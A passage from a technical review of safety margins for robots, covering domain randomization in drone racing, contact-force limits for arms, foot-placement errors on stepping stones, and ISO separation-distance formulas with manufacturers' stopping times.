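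They then built a drone with a maximum thrust of 12 times its weight and trained a policy on its full thrust range. The drone completed all 15 laps over five flights, reaching 108 km/h and 100% throttle. One flight used an old battery, whose voltage dropped so far that the motors lost much of their thrust. The drone flew more slowly but still passed every gate.

So a policy can run safely at a motor limit if its training included the error and it has slack in some other quantity. Here the drone flew slower laps when it lost thrust. Reaching a motor limit is also relatively harmless, because the hardware enforces the limit and running at 100% throttle breaks nothing. The limit that matters for safety is the edge of the gate, and the policy kept some distance from it. It flew closer to the edges than human pilots did, which Song and colleagues partly attribute to the motion-capture system that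 gave it nearly perfect position measurements. A drone relying only on its own camera would need more room.

A policy can also use an estimate of the limit at that moment. *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) combines an algorithm that identifies the motors' present maximum speed with a policy that adapts to it. This reduces the need to keep motor speed in reserve on every flight in case the battery is low, although the estimate can be wrong.

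### How much randomization a racing drone needs

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect of training for the error more directly. They estimated the physical parameters of a small racing drone from flight data, then trained policies on simulators in which each parameter varied by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. Each policy flew three times for 12 seconds, starting with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one:

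| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality | Average real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5, 5, 7 | 6.5 m/s |
| 10% | 46 | 39, 39, 38 | 7.1 m/s |
| 20% | 43 | 36, 35, 35 | 6.5 m/s |
| 30% | 41 | 37, 37, 37 | 6.4 m/s |

Without variation, the policy crashed in only 0.6% of 1,000 simulated flights but failed on every real flight. A variation of 10% was enough to make the policy work in real flights, and it did not reduce the number of gates passed in simulation.

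Simulation also overstated how much performance drops when policies are trained with more variation. Raising the variation from 10% to 30% reduced the number of gates passed by 11% in simulation but by only about 4% in reality, because the policy trained with less variation lost more performance when it moved to the real drone. A single policy trained to fly both this drone and a larger one passed 31 gates, so covering very different machines reduced performance considerably more.

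The amount of randomization needed depends on how hard the task pushes the drone. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), a small drone that flew to a target stayed level and stable even without randomization, although it held its height less accurately. Too much randomization made it perform much worse. The paper recommends randomizing mass, inertia, motors and thrust by 10% to 20%.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi. The drone used one camera and onboard motion sensors, and it beat three world-champion pilots. The team trained several policies, which let it choose between speed and reliability. It trained the most reliable policy with 50% variation in thrust and 40% in top motor speed. That policy took about 23 seconds for two laps and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, and most of its failures were related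 to development or hardware. The fastest policy trained with only 15% variation in both and took 16.56 seconds.

The policies were also trained with different safety margins. The real gates had openings 1.5 m wide, but the team trained with smaller ones. The gate-size setting was 0.40 m for the most reliable policy and 0.55 m for the fastest. The team also changed the rewards, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to reliability.

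During the fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%, but the drone still finished. An earlier racing study, *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023), also found that motor speeds differed from the modelled speeds in its fastest flight.

Bahnam and colleagues found that randomized simulation predicted real lap times well but crash rates poorly, because their simulator did not model errors in camera-based position estimates. The policies with published figures had failure rates of 12% and 15%. A racing team accepts these rates, but they would be far too high for a robot that works next to people.

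## Hardware experiments involving contact

Unlike a racing drone, which only has to avoid touching the gates, a robot that polishes, assembles or walks has to touch things, often while keeping the force or foot placement within narrow limits. Contact force starts abruptly, at a time and place the robot can estimate only roughly, and changes greatly with tiny differences in position.

### From millimetres to newtons

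If an arm holds its commanded position rigidly against a surface with a stiffness of 50 N/mm, a 1 mm error changes the force by 50 N. A real arm yields a little, so 50 N is an upper limit.

Under compliant control, the arm behaves like a spring attached to its commanded position. The arm's spring, with stiffness k_r, then presses against the surface's spring, with stiffness k_s, and each millimetre of error adds a force of

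k_r·k_s / (k_r + k_s)

| Stiffness of the arm | Extra force from a 1 mm error | Deflection under a 10 N sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 50 N | 0 mm |
| 50 N/mm | 25 N | 0.2 mm |
| 5 N/mm | 4.5 N | 2 mm |
| 1 N/mm | 1 N | 10 mm |

A compliant arm therefore needs a smaller margin for force but a larger one for position. Engineers can make the arm soft towards the surface and stiff along it if they know which way the surface faces. They usually tune these stiffnesses by hand. *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (Dawson, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) instead derives a compliant controller from the maximum permitted forces and torques.

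### The first few milliseconds

Compliance in software does little at the moment of impact, because the arm's mass is still moving. If a mass m hits a surface of stiffness k at speed v, and nothing absorbs energy, the force peaks at

v√(km)

When a 2 kg mass hits the same surface at 0.1 m/s, the contact force peaks at 32 N after 10 ms, and the mass has bounced off by 20 ms. The 127 ms delay that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* measured is more than six times as long as the whole contact. Halving the approach speed halves the peak force. At 0.1 m/s, a soft pad that lowers the stiffness to 5 N/mm reduces the peak to 10 N, and the pad acts without any delay.

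The time of impact is uncertain too. A foot coming down at 0.5 m/s onto ground that is 1 cm higher than expected lands 20 ms early.

Impacts are also a problem for barrier functions, which limit how fast h may fall while the robot moves smoothly. *Walk the PLANC* (Dai, Compton and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard walking model with smooth equations between footsteps and a separate rule that resets the robot's momentum at each footstep. The new momentum depends on where the foot lands, so an error in foot placement causes an error in speed at the start of the next step.

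### Polishing within force bounds

Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, tested a safety filter on an industrial arm, a UR10e, that polished an aluminium plate. The rate at which polishing removes material depends on the pressure and the tool's speed, so the force f has both a lower and an upper limit. Their barrier function is

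h = (f − f_min)(f_max − f)

which is positive only between the two. The limits change along the path, because less of the tool touches the plate near an edge and the same force then produces more pressure.

If the target force is 20 N and the bounds are 15% either side, the force can deviate from the target by at most 3 N. A rigid arm pressing on a surface with a stiffness of 50 N/mm would reach that limit with a position error of 0.06 mm.

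To test the filters, Kim and Sloth set the desired force outside the bounds, much as an edge-seeking policy might. The force left the bounds with the ordinary filter but stayed within them with the robust one, both in simulation and on the real arm. The simulated surface was 40% stiffer than the one in the filter's model and had seven times the damping.

The robust filter has one margin for disturbances in the applied force and another for the unknown stiffness and damping. The second margin grows with the square of the largest possible error in those values, so halving the error cuts the margin to a quarter. Kim and Sloth reduced this error during operation by ruling out stiffness and damping values inconsistent with the recorded motion. By their measure, this made the filter about 48% less conservative in simulation and 30% less on the arm.

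Kim and Sloth plot the forces but do not state how many newtons the ordinary filter overshot by, and they report no repeated trials. They also switched on each filter only after the force was within the bounds, so the experiment supports the robust filter for steady polishing but does not test it on first impact.

### A policy that presses too hard

*How Force Enters Matters* (Lee, 2026) gives the clearest overshoot figures. Lee tested a vision-language-action model that picked up cases of battery cells with a suction cup. The cells tolerate at most 15 N. The stack has a stiffness of about 5 N/mm, so by Lee's estimate the arm has to stop within about 2 mm after touching it. The policy receives a new observation only every 330 ms, so if it started to brake only after sensing contact, the arm could approach at no more than about 6 mm/s.

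Lee trained the policy on 100 demonstrations in which the arm pressed with 8 to 15 N of force and then retreated. Although the policy received the force readings, it kept pressing in all three of its runs until a separate safety layer stopped the arm, at measured forces between 15.4 and 18.7 N. With the same overshoot, the safety layer would have had to trip at 11.3 N to keep all three runs below 15 N.

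A modified policy received force readings only through a small added layer that scales and shifts the network's internal values. It stopped by itself in all nine runs, including three at a stack height that was not in the demonstrations. The median peak force was 2.5 N, but two runs reached 10.2 and 14.5 N. The 14.5 N peak was 0.5 N below the limit, a margin equivalent to 0.1 mm of travel, and a safety layer set to 11.3 N would have aborted that run. Nine runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 28%. Lee describes the robot results as a case study.

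Lee also took recorded observations, raised the forces in them, and fed them to both kinds of policy. At 8 N, each cancelled about a third of its commanded descent. At 12 N, the ordinary policy cancelled only 28%, while a modified one cancelled 115%, meaning it commanded a retreat. However, the version that made the nine picks cancelled only 13% at that force. Lee attributes its success mainly to a learned pattern of approaching slowly and retreating, because no reaction at the moment of contact would have been fast enough.

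### Other measurements of contact force

Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained a policy in simulation to respond to contact with a spring, a plane and a rail. The policy infers contact from the robot's recent motion, without a force sensor. It stayed below a 10 N reference while following a rough surface, about as well as a hand-tuned force controller. When a real arm inserted a peg with 0.02 mm of clearance, the average estimated force was less than half that of the baseline, and success rose from at most 22% to between 36% and 58%. These forces are estimates, and their average gives little information about peak forces.

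*Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026) uses two more informative measures, the share of time the force is above a safe level and the size of the excess. In one comparison, the excess averaged between 0.05 and 0.32 N. Other experiments use the limit only to decide when to stop. *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025), in which an arm learns to polish while varying its stiffness, ends an episode when the contact force reaches 25 N. As Lee's safety layer shows, the force can already be well over a limit by the time the arm stops.

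### Why disturbance observers miss impacts

Disturbance observers compensate well for a steady payload, but they smooth their estimates to suppress sensor noise, so an impact may be over before the estimate reflects it.

An observer with a gain of 100 per second has a smoothing time of 10 ms. In the 2 kg impact above, its estimate is only 14 N when the force peaks at 32 N, and still 16 N when the mass bounces off and the force returns to zero. A filter that uses this estimate corrects too little during the impact and then corrects for a force that no longer exists. Muraccioli and colleagues blamed a similar lag for the joint-speed violations that remained on their humanoid.

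The same problem appears in the theory. *PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an observer whose error bound, like Daş and Murray's, grows with the disturbance's rate of change. That rate is very large at impact, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful. The observer in *ADAPT* (2026), built for a humanoid, smooths an estimate that it updates every 20 ms, so the entire impact in the example could fall between two updates.

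Even a fast observer may not identify the source of a force. *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) reports that its raw estimate mixes forces on the feet, forces on the arm and model errors. If a polishing robot treated its intended 20 N of contact force as a disturbance, it would try to cancel that force.

Han and colleagues therefore keep the foot forces out of the disturbance estimate and calculate them separately from joint torques and body motion. In simulation, the calculated vertical force had a typical error of 2.7 N. It lagged the true force by 3 ms in one touchdown and by 9 ms in one lift-off, and the largest errors came near touchdown. Their real four-legged robot carried 11.5 kg, nearly its own weight, which suggests that the observer handles steady loads well. But the robot had no usable foot-force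 sensors, so they did not measure the error at impact on hardware.

### Landing on stepping stones

A walking robot on stepping stones has to place each foot on a stone, and its margin is the distance from the landing point to the nearest edge. Grandia, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, turn this into a barrier function. While a foot is in the air, the permitted region starts wide and shrinks until it matches the stone at touchdown. They enforce it in a predictive planner, in a faster controller that calculates the motor torques, or in both. In simulation, with the four-legged robot ANYmal, they found:

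| Foothold limit in the planner | Barrier in the fast controller | Missteps | Average misstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 5 of 28 | 1.4 mm |
| Barrier | No | 6 of 140 | 2.5 mm |
| Landing point only | No | 5 of 140 | 4.3 mm |
| Landing point only | Yes | 0 of 140 | – |
| Barrier | Yes | 0 of 140 | – |

In the first row, the robot soon lost its balance, because the fast controller made abrupt corrections that the planner had not allowed for.

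On the real ANYmal, Grandia and colleagues shrank each foothold region by 5 cm on every side to cover errors in the robot's estimated position. This margin is more than ten times the largest average misstep in simulation, and would leave a 10 cm target on a 20 cm stone. They report that the robot "rarely violated" the constraints, but give neither the size of the placement errors nor the number of trials. By their account, this was the first time barrier functions had worked for stepping stones on real hardware.

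### How far the feet miss

In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), Kim, Oh and colleagues used a learned policy to run their four-legged robot, Raibo, over stones, gaps and ramps at up to 4 m/s. Over 12 courses, its feet landed an average of 3.7 cm from their targets in simulation and 5.3 cm in reality.

The margin needed to keep nearly all landings within the edges is larger than the average error. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, keeping 99% of landings between two opposite edges takes a margin of 7.6 cm on each side with the simulation's errors, but 10.9 cm with the real robot's. With the 7.6 cm margin, the real robot would miss on about 7% of steps instead of 1%.

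The placement errors were larger after a 1.3 m jump, because errors in the robot's estimated motion built up during the long flight. Fast landings also made the real robot's feet bounce, which increased the placement error. Kim and colleagues reduced the bouncing by penalising impact speed during training. In separate tests with slippery feet, a box that tipped, and a stone 15 cm higher than on its map, the robot landed safely in all five trials of each.

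Raibo had a prepared map and received its position from a motion-capture system. Robots that depend on their own sensors probably need a larger safety margin. Montenegro, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Steps*, simulated a humanoid that needs its body's position to find its foot targets. Adding errors on the scale of 6 cm in position and 3° in direction raised its average foot error from 1.7 to 2.9 cm. They avoided this sensitivity by giving the targets relative to the foot on the ground.

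On simulated staircases with steps 12 cm high, giving the robot more room by lengthening each step from 30 to 35 cm raised the success rate from 56% to 89%. Falls caused by hitting the next step dropped from 39 to 7 in 100 attempts.

### Successful crossings and missing measurements

Other hardware studies count successful crossings. In *Dynamic Humanoid Locomotion over Uneven Terrain With Streamlined Perception-Control Pipeline* (2020), a humanoid aimed for the centres of stones twice as wide as its feet and crossed them in all 20 attempts. The humanoid in *STEP* (2026) also crossed stepping stones in all 20 attempts, using its own depth camera, and a 70 cm gap in 18 of 20. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. In *BeamDojo* (2025), a humanoid completed four of five real crossings, compared with one of five for a variant of the method.

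In one hardware test in *DTC* (2023), ANYmal missed a stone but did not fall. A count of successful crossings can therefore include some with misplaced feet, and it doesn't show how close the feet came to the edges.

*Learning Dynamic Bipedal Walking Across Stepping Stones* (2022) notes that the largest placement error determines the smallest stone a robot could have used. But it measures that error only in simulation and judges the real robot's steps by eye, because they are harder to measure on hardware. Dai and colleagues report a 97% success rate on their hardest simulated stones, but they give no foot-placement errors or trial count for the real humanoid, which also relied on motion capture and a prepared map. *MARCH* (2026) repeated its hardware test until the humanoid crossed four stones, so the successful crossing can't be used to estimate how often the robot would fail.

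## Margins required of robots in industrial use

In factories, engineers usually set the margin between a robot and a person by calculating how much distance the robot needs to stop before the person can reach it. A laser scanner or other sensor then slows or stops the robot whenever someone comes closer than that. Safety standards call this speed and separation monitoring.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. In February 2025, ISO published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the new edition absorbs most of the specification and puts the distance formula in a binding annex. The edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety near people depends on the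 whole application, including the workpiece and the program.

### The formula

The required distance is a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Error or delay it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped | Unpredictable human movement, all delays |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | Latency |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | Weak brakes, heavy payload |
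| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field unnoticed | Coarse sensor resolution |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Sensor error |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Calibration and tracking error |

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the standards assume, while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The safety system reacts after 0.1 s, and the robot then brakes uniformly to a stop in 0.3 s. The person walks for the full 0.4 s and covers 0.64 m. The robot travels 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking, so the first three terms add up to 0.89 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

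| Case | Person | Robot reacting | Robot braking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| Reaction takes 0.2 s | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 0.15 m | 1.15 m |
| Braking takes 0.6 s | 1.12 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 1.52 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 1.45 m |

Doubling the reaction time adds 26 cm, because both the person and the robot keep moving during the extra 0.1 s. Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, which improving the robot's model cannot reduce.

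The remaining terms depend mainly on the sensor. For a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects objects crossing it, the intrusion allowance in millimetres is 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object it reliably detects. If d is 30 mm, the allowance is 128 mm, and the total rises to 1.02 m before the two uncertainty terms are added.

Like the earlier calculation for the arm and the wall, the formula assumes that all errors have their worst values at the same time. But 1.6 m/s is a walking speed, and someone running at 3 m/s would need 56 cm more than the rule provides (last row of the table).

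### How long robots take to stop

Manufacturers publish stopping times for two kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts the motors' power at once and the brakes stop the arm. In a category 1 stop, the controller uses the motors to slow the arm before cutting their power.

Two data sheets from the manufacturer ABB report tests at full speed, full reach and full load, with one axis moving: ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the small IRB 1200 and ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760, which carries up to 450 kg. For the IRB 6760, which carries 200 kg, ABB's *Product specification* (2026) combines measurements and calculations. The figures below are for rotation about the base:

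| Robot | Category 0 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IRB 1200-7/0.7 | 0.23 s | 0.43 s |
| IRB 760 | 0.75 s, 32.9° | 1.19 s, 54.3° |
| IRB 6760-200/3.2 | 0.74 s, 47.8° | varies with load and speed |

The IRB 760 has a reach of 3.2 m, so the end of its arm travels about 3.0 m when it turns through 54.3°. In the same 1.19 s, a person walks 1.9 m, so these two terms alone require 4.9 m in the worst case. A category 0 stop requires 3.0 m. An engineer who calculated the distance for one kind of stop and installed the other could be wrong by almost two metres.

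Stopping time also depends on the direction of movement. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, from the manual for the Elite EC66 arm, reports tests at full speed with a 6 kg payload. The base stopped in 0.21 s. The shoulder took 0.50 s because it was moving the arm downward and had to brake against gravity.

A lightly loaded arm can travel further after a stop signal than a heavily loaded one. ABB explains that an arm which is still speeding up when it receives the signal keeps accelerating during a short delay, and a lighter load can let it gain more speed in that time. Stopping distances also vary with joint friction and the individual brakes. ABB therefore tells users to measure the stop with their own tool, load and speed before production starts, and suggests repeating the measurement during yearly maintenance.

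A learned model can replace some of these measurements. *Safe Stopping Distances and Times in Industrial Robotics* describes a neural network trained on repeated stops of a simulated and a real robot. The network predicted stopping distances well for new starting conditions within the range of its training data, but notably worse outside it.

### Sensing delays in a work cell

Unlike a simple light curtain, cameras can distinguish a person from a trolley and measure distance continuously, but they take longer to react. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the delay on a KUKA iiwa arm by having the robot's controller switch on a lamp in the camera's view and timing how long the robot took to slow to a safe speed. The longest delays occurred when the lamp came on just after the camera had taken an image, because the system had to finish processing that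 image before starting on the next, so most of the steps happened twice.

They compared four ways of finding a person in the image. They also timed the robot as it tightened three screws on an engine block while someone worked beside it:

| Method | Longest delay | Person's travel | Depth error | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the body's joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
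| Draw a box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline the person | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Outline each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 s |
| No sensor, always slow | – | – | – | 35.1 s |

Even the shortest of these delays is more than twice the 127 ms that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* measured on its arm.

The robot in these tests slowed down near the person instead of stopping. Its reduced speed, between 50 and 200 mm/s depending on the body part, kept the force of a collision within the specification's limits. Standards call this second approach power and force limiting. A robot that relies on it all the time needs no separation distance, but its cycle took 30% longer than with the laser scanner (bottom row).

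The methods with the shortest and longest delays had almost the same cycle time, although the one with the longest delay required 0.8 m more for the person's movement. This was probably because the worker was usually either right beside the robot or well away from it. In a cell where people often pass at a distance of one metre, the larger margin would increase the cycle time more.

However, Bricher and Müller's distances are too short by the standard's formula. They allow only 5 mm for the robot's movement, which is how far it travels while the computer reads its joint angles. The robot can also keep approaching during the camera's delay, which could add as much as 0.49 m at its top speed of 1.6 m/s, even for the fastest method. They also leave out the stopping distance, because their robot only slows down. Longer distances would cancel at least some of the time saved.

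The methods also failed to detect the person at all in certain poses. No amount of added distance solves this, because the robot does not slow down for someone the camera has missed. Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study with one person and one task, and state that the system is not certified for safety.

A robot can add delay after the sensor has reacted. According to Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021), the arm may take up to 500 ms to reach its reduced limits after an external signal, long enough for a person to walk 0.8 m.

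### What a shorter distance costs or saves

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) compared the required distance with where people stood. They used a camera to record operators' positions over several shifts in two working factory cells. The operators spent most of their time in a small area in front of the workpiece and rarely entered large parts of the protected zone.

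Because the zone depends on the robot's speed, its size involves a trade-off. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but people just passing through it cause needless stops. Shrinking the zone prevents some of these stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues replayed the recorded movements against several permitted zones and chose the one with the lowest expected loss of time.

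In one cell, this reduced the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. If the 0.89 m distance in the earlier example were cut by the same proportion, with unchanged brakes, the robot would have to move about 18% slower. Even so, productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average. The paper attributes the potential gain to fewer unnecessary stops, but does not report how the robot's speed or the number of stops changed. Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the underlying data, so the variation between shifts is also unknown.

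The smaller zone still satisfied the separation formula, so the study shows that the original combination of speed and distance was inefficient, but it doesn't show that the formula requires too much distance. To test the formula, researchers would need to record how much room remained each time the robot stopped for an approaching person.

Larger savings are possible if the zone changes while the robot moves. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scalera and colleagues in which a controller with continuously changing zones cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. That method assumes that the robot knows the person's position, and researchers usually test such methods in simulation or a laboratory. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that methods with continuous tracking can let a robot keep working with a person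 about 0.2 m away. The formula gives roughly the same distance for an almost stationary robot with a 0.1 s reaction time, since the standards assume a human speed of 2 m/s at distances below 0.5 m.

Even at a lower speed, a real system can need considerably more distance than the idealised example suggests. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a distance of about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s. With the example's reaction time and brakes, the arm would need about 0.5 m at that speed, excluding the sensor terms.

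Companies may also keep an inefficient margin because changing it is expensive. A new zone requires a new risk assessment, and Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any more companies for their tests. They cite a survey of German robot integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of robots working near people, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation.

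### Safety limits inside the robot

Some industrial arms enforce limits on their own motion. The UR10e continuously calculates its stopping distance and slows down if that distance might exceed a limit set by the user. A safety function repeats the calculation and cuts the power if the distance exceeds the limit. This serves the same purpose as a barrier function that includes the braking distance, but it runs on safety-rated hardware.

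Universal Robots lists a tolerance for each limit:

| Limit | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Tool position | 40 mm |
| Tool speed | 50 mm/s |
| Stopping time | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | 40 mm |
| Force at the tool | 25 N |

In normal operation, the arm returns to a position to within 0.05 mm. The tolerance on its position limit is 800 times as large, so the arm's usual accuracy is a poor guide to the margin a safety function needs. The force tolerance is too coarse for delicate work because it exceeds the 15 N that the battery cells in Lee's experiment could withstand. A policy that handles such parts needs a separate, finer limit.

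The manual also gives a probability of dangerous failure for most of these functions of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in roughly eight million hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 25 million hours without a failure. None of the robot experiments with safety filters or learned policies comes close to this much evidence. However, the figure covers only faults in the safety function, not a user who enters the wrong payload or a person who runs.

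### A policy that uses all the permitted speed

The separation formula can also be used to set a speed limit. In the worked example, a robot 0.89 m from the person may approach at 1 m/s, and one 0.6 m away at 0.65 m/s. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes the formula as a speed limit and uses it to plan the fastest permitted motion. Rewarding a learned policy for speed would likewise encourage it to move as fast as the limit allows.

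Running at the maximum permitted speed is safe if every term in the formula is a true upper bound. But suppose an assumption fails in one approach out of 1,000, for example because someone runs or the brakes have worn, and that these failures are independent of what the robot is doing. A conventional robot that is at its maximum permitted speed in 5% of approaches would be at that speed when an assumption fails once in 20,000 approaches. An edge-seeking policy that is at that speed in 95% of approaches would do so about once in 1,050, even though the required distance is the same.

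Rated limits outside the policy can prevent the robot from exceeding the permitted speed, but a policy that repeatedly triggers them stops production and strains the machine. For the IRB 6760-200/3.2 at its nominal load, ABB gives a maximum acceleration of 50 m/s² in an emergency stop, compared with 27 m/s² in controlled motion. If retraining changes the arm's speeds or postures, the engineer has to check that the measured stopping distances still apply.

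Accident records could help test these margins if investigators established the robot's stopping distance, the system's delay or the person's speed. A report that a robot struck someone is not enough, because the cause may have been a disabled scanner or an unexpected restart.
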